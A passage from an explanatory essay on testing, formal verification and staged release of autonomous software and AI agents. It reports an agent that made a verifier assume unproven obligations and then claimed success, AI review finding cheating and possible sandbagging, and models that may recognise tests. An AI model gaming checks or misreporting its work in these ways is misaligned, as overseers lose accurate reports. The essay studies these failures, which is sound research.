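In 2023, Feng and colleagues published a method in Nature that uses machine learning to decide when other road users should act dangerously. In *TeraSim*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) say that this method speeds up the estimation of crash rates by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. They built it into an open-source traffic simulator, also called TeraSim, in which road users mostly behave as in recorded traffic. Occasionally a driver closing in on a much slower vehicle fails to react, or a pedestrian runs across the road against a red light. Sun and colleagues calibrated these events to real crash statistics, and the simulator makes them more frequent around the car under test.

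Sun and colleagues tested the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes. The planner crashed 0.00416 times per mile, or once every 240 miles. They compare this with 1.86 crashes per million miles for human drivers, a rate about 2,000 times lower.

The human figure is close to the national rate of police-reported crashes. Counting crashed vehicles instead, as in a fair robotaxi comparison, would reduce the ratio to about 1,300. Some of the simulated crashes may also have been too minor for anyone to report. These corrections are far too small to explain the difference, so in this simulator the planner seems to drive much worse than people do. It is less clear how it would do on a real road. The planner received the exact position of every object and the state of every traffic light, so the estimate leaves out crashes caused by failing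 to see something.

Sun and colleagues did not compare their estimate with the record of real cars running Autoware. Calibrating the simulator to crashes by human drivers also does not show how people would react to a self-driving car. In one of their examples, a vehicle cuts in front of the self-driving car, which brakes to a stop and then pulls away so slowly that the simulated driver behind runs into it, though a real driver might have braked in time.

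*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check a simulator against real-world driving. In its example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The check requires 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, but these results give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises confidence to 91%. The simulator passes only after engineers improve it and its near-miss rate rises to 2.9%.

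The engineers then run 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and get a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval of 2.69% to 2.98%. That interval is much too narrow for real driving, because they have checked the simulator's accuracy only to within two percentage points.

A simulator's crashes are much harder to check against real data than its near misses. If a car crashes in one scenario in a million, 500 real scenarios will almost certainly contain no crash, so a simulator in which the car never crashes will appear accurate. Zhao and colleagues recognize this problem and think engineers must also rely on evidence about the simulator's physics and how carefully its developers built it. They add that missing real hazards is far more dangerous than producing crashes that would never happen, so a fair test should treat the two errors differently.

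A direct check needs many real crashes. Waymo has had enough injury crashes for one, but a company with a new car has not.

### Scenario-based testing

Many developers test cars on a set of difficult scenarios without estimating a crash rate. An engineer might start with a left turn across oncoming traffic, vary the speeds, distances and weather, and check whether the car handles each version safely. She can run the scenarios in a simulator, on a test track or on public roads.

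A car that passes every test scenario still has an unknown failure rate, because a list of scenarios does not show how often each one occurs in real driving. Zhao and colleagues calculate the rate by dividing all driving into classes of scenario, multiplying the car's failure probability in each class by that class's share of real driving, and adding the results. Engineers have to measure those shares, which change when a city builds or digs up roads.

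They also need a rule for when to stop testing. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the rule in ISO 21448, an international standard for driving automation. The car must cover a distance of −ln(α)/A without hazardous behavior, where A is the highest acceptable rate of such behavior and α is the accepted risk of wrongly passing the car. With α at 5%, the distance is about 3/A, which is the 3/n bound rearranged. The rule applies only if the test routes adequately cover the hazardous scenarios, including those nobody has identified yet, so engineers cannot be sure that it applies.

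Zhao and colleagues show that tests sampled from ordinary driving sometimes find more faults than scenario-based tests. Suppose a fault causes a failure in one of every 100,000 real scenarios, always in fog, and the engineers can run 10,000 tests. If they choose scenarios at random from real driving, they have about a 10% chance of finding the fault. If they instead divide the tests equally among 100 classes of scenario, fog gets 100 tests. When fog makes up one in 1,000 real scenarios, the car fails in 1% of fog tests, and the engineers have a 63% chance of finding the fault. But if fog makes up a fifth of real scenarios, the car fails in only one in 20,000 fog tests, and their chance drops to 0.5%.

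Cleverly designed scenarios may also reveal mostly faults that rarely cause failures, like many of those in Adams's IBM data, and fixing these would do little to make the car safer.

### Time horizons for software agents

Tests of software agents usually measure whether an agent can do a task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarizes the results as a time horizon, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR rates each task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to do it. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to how their success rate falls as tasks get longer. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which its predicted success rate is 50%.

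*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original results, and the update found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse when the work required judgment. METR's staff didn't find any of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

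Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's results for a model from late 2025. The first two rows of the table are METR's, and the rest come from a curve of the same type drawn through those two points.

| Success rate | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
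| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |
| 99.9% | 0.1 seconds |
| 99.9999% | A millionth of a second |

No human task takes a millionth of a second, so the last row is not a real prediction. METR measured where the agent succeeds about half the time, and the curve's shape far from that point is an assumption. Newer models do much better at an 80% success rate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a task length of about four hours at that rate for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

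METR does not report a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that broken tasks would have a large effect on the result. If one task in 100 has a faulty scoring program that rejects correct work, even a perfect agent will appear to fail 1% of the time.

Real work also seems harder than the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve its models. Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and nine minutes for Google's. These figures are only roughly comparable with METR's four hours, because METR times people who are new to a task, and a specialist may finish the same work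 several times faster.

### Repeated runs and harmful actions

An agent with a 50% success rate might succeed every time on half of its tasks, or half the time on every task. In the first case, a user can find out which tasks to trust it with, but in the second, she has to check every result. METR gives each agent six attempts at each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, a model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

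Six attempts are too few to establish reliability on a task. An agent that fails 39% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding six times in a row.

Failing a task is also different from doing harm. An agent that gives up on a bug fix has failed but may have damaged nothing, while one that fixes the bug and adds a security flaw will count as a success if the tests don't detect the flaw. To measure how often an agent does harm, developers must check every run for harmful actions, including the successful ones.

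METR's evaluation of one agent involves about 1,000 runs. If reviewers found no harmful action in them, the 3/n upper bound on the rate of harmful runs would be 0.3%. That is too low, because the agent attempted each task about six times, and attempts at the same task are not independent. Counting the roughly 170 different tasks gives a bound of 1.8%. To show that an agent does harm in fewer than one in a million tasks, a developer would need three million independent, representative tasks without a harmful action.

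### Forecasting rare behavior

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so testers can calculate how likely it is to give a particular answer, even if it has never given that answer in a test. Jones, Tong and colleagues used these probabilities to forecast failures from small samples in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They generated queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and calculated the probability that several Claude models would give a specific harmful answer to each query.

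They wanted to use a small sample of queries to predict the highest probability of a harmful answer among a much larger number. They fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities in the sample, after a transformation suggested by extreme value theory, which analysts also use to extrapolate from near misses. Suppose the most dangerous 1% of queries each have at least a 1 in 10^6 chance of getting the harmful answer, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent falls by a third, from six to four, and the method assumes that it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have about a 1 in 460 chance of getting the harmful answer, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

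When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the rest were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. It is better for a safety test to forecast too high than too low, but a developer who relies on a single forecast could still be badly misled.

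They also sampled full answers from one model and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of whether any query would succeed more than half the time were right in 75% of cases.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 so they could check the results, while a popular model may receive billions of queries a day. They also drew the small and large samples from the same set of queries, but real attackers change their questions when the old ones fail, so the worst real query could be much more effective than forecast. The method would be harder to apply to coding agents, because one attempt at a task can take hours and searching for a keyword can't identify a subtle security flaw.

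### Tests that a model can recognize

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one of every 1,000 real tasks, but recognizes 99% of tests and never does harm in those. It would have a 97% chance of completing 3,000 tests without doing harm. Its developer would then claim, with 95% confidence, that it does harm in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks. If more tests of the same kind also showed no harm, the developer would claim an even lower rate, further from the true one.

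METR looked for a related problem, deliberate underperformance, when it evaluated GPT-5 before release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of the model's written reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be doing this. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. This evidence is useful, but it depends partly on the model writing down its real reasons, and METR expects extending the approach to more capable models to take considerable work.

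Developers can make tests harder to recognize by building them from records of real use. Such records also resemble future queries more closely than invented queries do, which is why Jones and colleagues recommend them. But an agent that acts on live websites during a test can do real harm, as Claude did when it sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Cutting off internet access, as Anthropic has since done, prevents such accidents but may help a model tell a test from real work.

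## Formal proof and its limits

No number of tests can cover every situation a program could face. In formal verification, engineers state precisely what the program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that it does so for every possible input.

### A speed limiter

Consider a small program that limits the speed of a delivery robot. It receives a requested speed r and a limit L, and sends a speed s to the motor. Its specification, the precise statement of what it must do, could be that for every r and every L ≥ 0,

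0 ≤ s ≤ L.

A programmer might set the robot's speed s to the smaller of the requested speed r and the limit L. An attempt to prove this version correct fails, because a request of −5 would send the robot backwards. If she replaces negative results with zero, the proof has three cases: s is 0 when r is negative, r when r is between 0 and L, and L when r is above L. These cases cover every pair of r and L with a valid limit. If r and L are 32-bit numbers, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take almost 600 years.

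A program that always sends 0 also meets this specification, although its robot never moves. To exclude it, the programmer has to add that s equals r whenever r is within the limit. Even then, the proof covers only the number the program sends to the motor. The robot may still roll down a steep hill faster than L. And if L is in kilometres per hour but the motor expects miles per hour, the robot will drive 60% too fast even though the proof is valid.

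Larger programs need many such statements. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank ledger in which creating an account that does not yet exist must give it a balance of zero. A program that also emptied every other account would satisfy this rule, so the ledger needs further rules. The paper's benchmark has 2,705 specifications for 743 functions, or between three and four per function on average.

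### Checking a proof

Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Coq, a small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, explain that Coq's search tools can use any method because the kernel checks whatever they produce. For the same reason, an unreliable AI model can write the proof.

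Other verifiers, such as Dafny, turn a program and its specification into logical formulas, called proof obligations, and give them to an automatic solver. This takes less human effort, but users have to trust a larger and more complicated tool.

Proof is useful when failures are slow to appear because its validity doesn't depend on how often an input occurs. It rules out the slowest of Adams's IBM faults as firmly as one that appears daily, provided the fault violates the specification. Proof also helps when software changes. Engineers have to recheck the proof after every update, but this usually takes minutes or hours, whereas collecting new operating experience can take years. An assessor using Conservative Bayesian Inference can count the proof towards her prior confidence that the program has no faults.

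Verified software can still fail for three reasons. The specification may be wrong or incomplete, for example because it includes a false assumption. Unverified code or hardware around the program may be faulty. Or the verification tools may have accepted an invalid proof.

### How verified software has fared

CompCert is a compiler that translates C source code into processor instructions. Its developers proved in Coq that the translation preserves the behavior of any well-defined source program.

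Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, because a compiler that disagreed with the majority was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code. The method would miss a mistake that all the compilers shared, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson's separately written programs gave the same wrong answer much more often.

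CompCert's wrong translations came from its unverified front end, which reads the source code. Its description of one processor also left out the maximum size of a number in an instruction, so CompCert could generate an instruction containing too large a number, though the next tool in the chain rejected it. CompCert's main developer then extended the verified part. Yang and colleagues tested the new version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code. All the other compilers they tested had bugs in the stages that optimize code, which CompCert's proofs cover.

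Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed the bugs discovered later in CompCert and found none in the verified parts. Most were in the last stage, which writes out the processor's instructions. One made CompCert generate incorrect code for copying memory on four types of processor, without warning. Monniaux and Boulmé think systematic testing of that stage would address such errors. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a control system for nuclear plants that uses CompCert but strictly avoids the extensions that CompCert's proof does not cover.

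seL4 is an operating-system kernel, like the one in Linux, and keeps programs from interfering with each other. Its proofs reach down to the C code and, on some processors, to the final binary code. According to seL4's developers, they also exclude whole classes of common errors, such as buffer overflows, though not every configuration has every proof.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. For ARM processors, the proofs take about 340 lines of assembly code to be correct. They leave out about 1,200 lines that start the system. They also assume that the hardware works as modelled, and that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. The proof that secrets do not leak excludes timing channels, in which an attacker learns a secret from how long an operation takes.

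A short list of assumptions like this lets reviewers concentrate on a few thousand lines of code and some facts about the hardware. But users have to keep the assumptions true. A company that adds a network card with direct memory access and an unverified driver can lose the guarantee without changing the kernel.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data on several servers. They found 16 bugs, none in the verified protocols that coordinate the servers. Even mature unverified systems of this kind often have protocol bugs.

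Most of the 16 bugs were in the few hundred lines that connect verified code to everything else. Verdi's server crashed when a client's request arrived in pieces, because the code that read from the network was written to receive it all at once. Chapar's algorithms required a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages, so an old update could overwrite a newer one. IronFleet's verification tool could accept an incorrect program if the operating system interrupted the tool at the wrong moment. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing kit for these boundaries that automatically detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

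### Proofs written by AI

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read, but the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

The checkers first had to make sure that Alpöge had proved the right statement. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that they compared it with the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. They also used several independent kernels. A bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another written in a different programming language, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians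 must rely on machines to check new results*. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checking programs have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof.

Such care is necessary because Lean has accepted invalid proofs. In July, a kernel bug led Lean to accept an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, published by Ramana Kumar. The developers issued a fix one hour after receiving a report, according to their account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that an independent checker, nanoda, did not share this bug but had one of its own, and that a single malicious proof could exploit both. In September, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem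 that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean marking a nonsensical proof as checked because of a fault outside the kernel, in how Lean handles text.

Monniaux and Boulmé considered it very unlikely that anyone would exploit a bug in a proof checker by accident. This is more reassuring for proofs written by people in good faith than for proofs written by an AI model that makes millions of attempts and keeps whatever the checker accepts. Independent checkers therefore matter more for AI-written proofs.

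Software seldom comes with a short, agreed statement of what must be proved, as the Riemann hypothesis has long had. Benchmarks usually supply the specification, and AI models have improved quickly on them. On DafnyBench, where a model has to restore missing hints so that a verifier accepts a program, the best result rose from about 68% to about 89%, and at least one model solved about 96% of the problems (*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, 2026). Whole projects are harder. In August 2026, the best agent in Ye and colleagues' tests fully solved 27 of 43 software projects in which it had to write both the code and the proofs.

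Specifications that people supply can be wrong too. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy, or that the reference code violated it. These proofs revealed several errors that the researchers had missed when reviewing the benchmark by hand.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports on a larger project in which agents wrote almost all of about 78,000 lines of security software and proved it against 49,280 obligations. The proofs show that a few components, such as the AES cipher, compute the right result. For most others, including every network protocol, they show only that the code avoids errors such as reading outside an array.

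An agent writing code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, swapped two fields in the calculation of the encryption keys. The verifier accepted every proof and the initial handshake worked, but the first encrypted message failed when Philipp connected the program to an independent implementation. No specification covered the order of the fields. In another component, a routine was correct only for the smallest of several key sizes, and standard test data for the larger sizes exposed the error.

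The agent also cheated by telling the verifier to assume some obligations it could not prove, then reporting success. After Philipp forbade this, it marked many pieces of code as exempt from proof. He could not ban exemptions automatically because some code legitimately needs them, so a person has to look for misuse.

AI has made this kind of assurance much cheaper. One component took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer took about six weeks to do similar work by hand. Philipp estimates that costs fell by a factor of 20 to 40, but he bases this on a single comparison.

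Another team of agents built lean-zip, a compression program. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that didn't shrink the data at all would also satisfy that theorem. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent ran the program 105 million times on unusual and malformed inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found that a 156-byte file listing an enormous size for its contents could crash the unverified code that opens archives. It also found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses.

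The table sorts the faults in these four cases by location. It omits a few CompCert crashes that Yang and colleagues do not trace to a cause.

| Software | Specification | Unverified surroundings | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, in the Csmith tests | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Philipp's security software | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 28 faults, 19 were in the surroundings of the verified code. The faults are not a random sample, since investigators deliberately searched the boundaries of verified code. AI may well change the proportions. If agents can verify parsers and network code with little effort too, fewer faults will remain there, and a larger share will be in the specification. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) similarly predicts that the bottleneck will shift to translating what people want into a formal statement.

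A high acceptance rate is weak evidence that programs are correct if their specifications require little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs for simple coding tasks, using a method from earlier research. Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of them on one benchmark, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be. The verifier confirmed, for example, that these programs would finish running, but not that they would give the right answer. The method's instructions did not ask for a statement of the expected result, so the finding is a reason to doubt the 99.1% as a measure of correctness, not to doubt the model's ability.

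Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires every proof to refer to a written specification, but 11% and 15% of its verified programs on two other benchmarks failed hidden tests. The verifier accepted programs that met a specification weaker than the task. In the paper's example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only a non-negative result, so it can return 0 when given 5, 3 and 7.

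### Neural networks

Engineers can prove some properties of a neural network if its inputs have clear meanings. A well-studied example is a set of 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance between the drone and another aircraft and the speed of each, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

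Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). Each network has 300 units that output their input or zero, whichever is larger. A unit is therefore either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off units the whole network is a linear function, which a solver can check. There are 2³⁰⁰ patterns, too many to check one at a time, so Reluplex checks both states of a unit only when it has to. It proved that most of the networks would not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was close, straight ahead and approaching. It found counterexamples to some other properties.

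This is useful evidence about the networks' advice, but it doesn't prove that two aircraft will never collide. Whether they collide also depends on how accurate the sensors are, how quickly the drone turns and what the other aircraft does.

A network that processes camera images is much harder to verify, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Researchers instead prove local robustness, meaning that the network gives the same answer when every pixel of a particular image changes by a tiny amount. Such a proof does not cover larger changes, such as the same pedestrian carrying an umbrella.

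### Monitors and verified controllers

Another approach leaves the network unverified and limits what it can do, as in the self-driving car that Zhao and colleagues assumed. A simple monitor hands control to a verified braking program before it is too late to stop. For a car at speed v, with a reaction time t and braking deceleration b, the stopping distance is

vt + v²/(2b).

A car travelling at 15 metres per second needs about 22 metres to stop, given a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared. The monitor lets the network drive as long as the nearest obstacle is farther away than that. It also has to allow for the worst the network could do before the next check, such as accelerating. Engineers can then prove that the car will stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle, however badly the network drives.

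The proof assumes that the monitor has the obstacle's correct position. This assumption is the design's weak point if detecting the obstacle requires another neural network. A monitor is therefore most convincing when a simple instrument can measure everything it needs, such as the temperature in a reactor. Monitors also work well for some limits on software agents. For example, a program between an agent and a bank can enforce a daily spending limit without analyzing the agent's reasons for a payment.

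### Why "does not hit a pedestrian" resists specification

An engineer might require that the distance between a car and every pedestrian always stays above zero. No car can guarantee this, because somebody might step out from behind a van two metres ahead, and people can walk into even a parked car.

To prove that a self-driving car will not hit pedestrians, an engineer needs an assumption about how they move. A car at 30 miles an hour that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared takes about 2.4 seconds to stop. In that time a person walks about 3.6 metres but can run 12. If the specification assumes that people may run at any moment, the car has to slow down for almost everyone on the pavement. If it assumes that they walk, the proof does not cover a child running after a ball. Choosing between safety and useful speed is a policy decision that cannot be settled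 by proof.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017, makes such assumptions explicit. For a car following another, it requires a gap of at least

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c).

Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The rear car accelerates at no more than a during that time and then brakes at b or more, while the front car brakes at c or less. If these limits hold and the rear car brakes whenever the gap becomes too small, it will not hit the car in front.

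The required gap depends heavily on the assumed limits. For two cars travelling at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 and c = 8 metres per second squared, the gap is about 13 metres if the rear car can also brake at 8, but 40 metres if it is guaranteed to brake only at 4. If the front car hits a wall and stops dead, 40 metres is too short, because the rear car needs 65 metres to stop.

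RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash, which is weaker than never being in one. It also covers only driving decisions, so engineers still have to show that the car perceives the road correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest combining several sensing systems whose errors are nearly independent. Engineers could then test each system with roughly 100,000 hours of data instead of a billion. This reduction depends on the kind of independence that Knight and Leveson's experiment called into question, although a camera and a radar fail for different physical reasons.

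### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending proof to AI systems in general. Under their approach, a world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier certifies that the system meets the specification within the model. The certificate may be a bound on the probability of harm instead of an absolute guarantee. The researchers argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their systems are safe.

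If formal proof could show that autonomous software is safe, a regulator would not have to wait for failures. She could examine the model and the specification before release and use a proof checker to verify the proof.

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. In his essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has sufficiently detailed models, or the measurements to go with them, for dangers involving biology or human society. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) identifies a gap between what people want and what they specify, and another between a model and reality. It argues that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed.

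Experience with software models supports the critics. *Specula* (2026) reports that AI-written models of existing programs often omit important behavior and include states that the programs never reach. A city, unlike those programs, has no source code to compare with a model.

One reply is that a world model can be cautious instead of accurate. For example, it doesn't need to predict where a pedestrian will go if it allows for every path at up to 10 metres per second, though the car will then have to drive more slowly. Supporters can also start with narrow tasks, such as writing cryptographic code, where most of the relevant world is already formal and Philipp's results suggest that proof is now practical. Testing also relies on assumptions about the world, which testers usually don't list.

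These are good reasons to use proof for software components and simple controllers. They are much weaker for a general-purpose agent, because its certificate could be far more precise than anyone's confidence in the underlying world model would justify. Suppose a certificate limits catastrophic failures to one in a billion hours, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits a situation that causes a catastrophic failure every 100,000 hours. The expected failure rate is then about one in 10 million hours, 100 times the certified limit, and a better proof would not reduce it.

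Developers can look for omissions in the model a proof relies on by recording every time the world departs from that model, such as when a pedestrian moves faster than it allows. Most of these departures will be harmless, and they should be far more common than catastrophes, so a developer could learn that the proof no longer applies before anyone is hurt. This method works only for quantities the system measures, and those measurements may not reveal a situation that nobody thought to include in the model.

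## Staged review and staged release

When nobody can prove a system safe or test it for long enough, a developer can still introduce it in steps. In a staged release, the system gets more users, a larger area or more independence only after it has done well on a smaller scale. In staged review, people check every decision at first and fewer later.

Staging limits harm, because an undiscovered fault can affect only the people in the current stage. It also gives the developer evidence for deciding whether to begin the next stage, but only if the current stage lasts longer than it takes to detect a fault.

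Suppose a company releases an app to 1,000 people in the first week, 10,000 in the second and a million in the third. The app has a fault that harms one in 500 people on the day they start using it. If they notice at once, the company will hear of about two cases in the first week and can stop the release. If the harm takes a month to notice, the company will hear no complaints in the first two weeks and will release the app to everyone. The early stages then won't limit the harm, because the fault will have harmed about 2,000 people before the first of them complains.

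### Utah's AI prescriptions

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. Patients scan their faces with an app made by Nolla Health, a New York company, and answer questions about their medical history. The software scores the acne and chooses from eight creams and gels. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review.

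According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before a pharmacy receives it. The AI then treats another 400 patients without waiting for approval, and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a sample of at least 10%. HealthDay reports monthly checks, while KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes a weekly sample.

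If the physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the 3/n bound puts the error rate below about 3%. If they find none in the first 500, the bound falls to 0.6%. But a perfect record is unlikely if every disagreement counts as an error. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that Nolla's system agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests, so physicians might disagree with it about three or four of the first 100 patients. Someone then has to decide which disagreements are errors and which are matters of taste. If four are errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 9%.

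The bounds also cover only the errors that a physician can see in a prescription. She can judge whether a cream suits the photographs and the medical history, but not how the patient's skin will react. Suppose a harmful reaction takes six weeks to appear, and the app enrolls 500 patients at a steady rate over ten weeks. By then, only the 200 patients from the first four weeks have used their cream for six weeks. If none of them has had a reaction, the upper bound is 1.5% instead of 0.6%. If the app enrolls all 500 patients in five weeks, nobody has used a cream for six weeks by the end of enrollment, so the record contains no evidence about such reactions.

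A stage that ends after a fixed number of patients gets shorter as the app becomes more popular. A minimum duration for each stage would solve this problem.

The pilot has other ways to find late side effects. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes weekly check-ins with patients and monthly reports to the state on any outcomes the company has observed. The company must also report adverse events within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. But it can report only the events it hears about, and patients who stop using the app may be the ones whose skin got worse.

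Acne creams are a sensible place to start because their likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The same stages would provide much weaker evidence of safety for a drug with rare but serious side effects. KSL reports that Nolla is exploring birth control. Fewer than one in 1,000 women who take the combined pill develop a blood clot in a year, so 500 patients would probably have no clots, even if the company followed them for a year.

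Pooling the medicines is another weakness. If the first 100 patients are spread evenly over eight medicines, each medicine has only 12 or 13 prescriptions, and a perfect record for one medicine gives an upper bound of about 21%. Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, avoided this problem. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, so a perfect record in one class gives an upper bound of 1.2%.

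In the last stage, each wrong prescription has a one-in-ten chance of being sampled, so the AI would write about ten wrong prescriptions, on average, before a physician looked at one. If the sample is reviewed monthly, the physician may not see it for several more weeks. This schedule is adequate for monitoring a stable system with mild side effects, but too slow to catch a bad software update.

### How much reviewers catch

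Reviewers also miss errors. In 2001 the software engineers Barry Boehm and Victor Basili estimated that peer review catches about 60% of defects, based on earlier studies whose results varied widely. The quick reviews that many programmers do today may catch fewer.

If the Utah physicians caught only 60% of wrong prescriptions, finding no errors in 100 prescriptions would put the upper bound on the AI's error rate at 5% instead of 3%. The state could measure the physicians' catch rate by planting known errors in the review queue. If they caught 30 of 50 planted errors, their estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 74%. The planted errors would have to be as hard to spot as the AI's own for the estimate to apply.

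Comparing two reviewers' findings is another way to estimate how many errors reviewers miss. Cybernews reports that two physicians review every prescription in Utah's first stage. Suppose each records a decision before seeing the other's. The first finds six errors, the second finds five, and three are on both lists. The second physician found half of the errors that the first found, so she probably found about half of all errors. Since she found five, the total is about ten. Together they found eight, so they probably missed about two.

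This estimate assumes that the physicians miss errors independently. If some errors are hard for everyone, both physicians will miss them, and the estimate will be too low. In the extreme case, both find the same five easy errors, and the calculation implies that none remain.

The number of reviewers also has to keep up with output. At the company with 802 developers that set out to double its output, merged code changes more than tripled, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. If human review catches 60% of the defects in the changes it covers, and defects per change stay constant, almost four times as many defects now get past reviewers.

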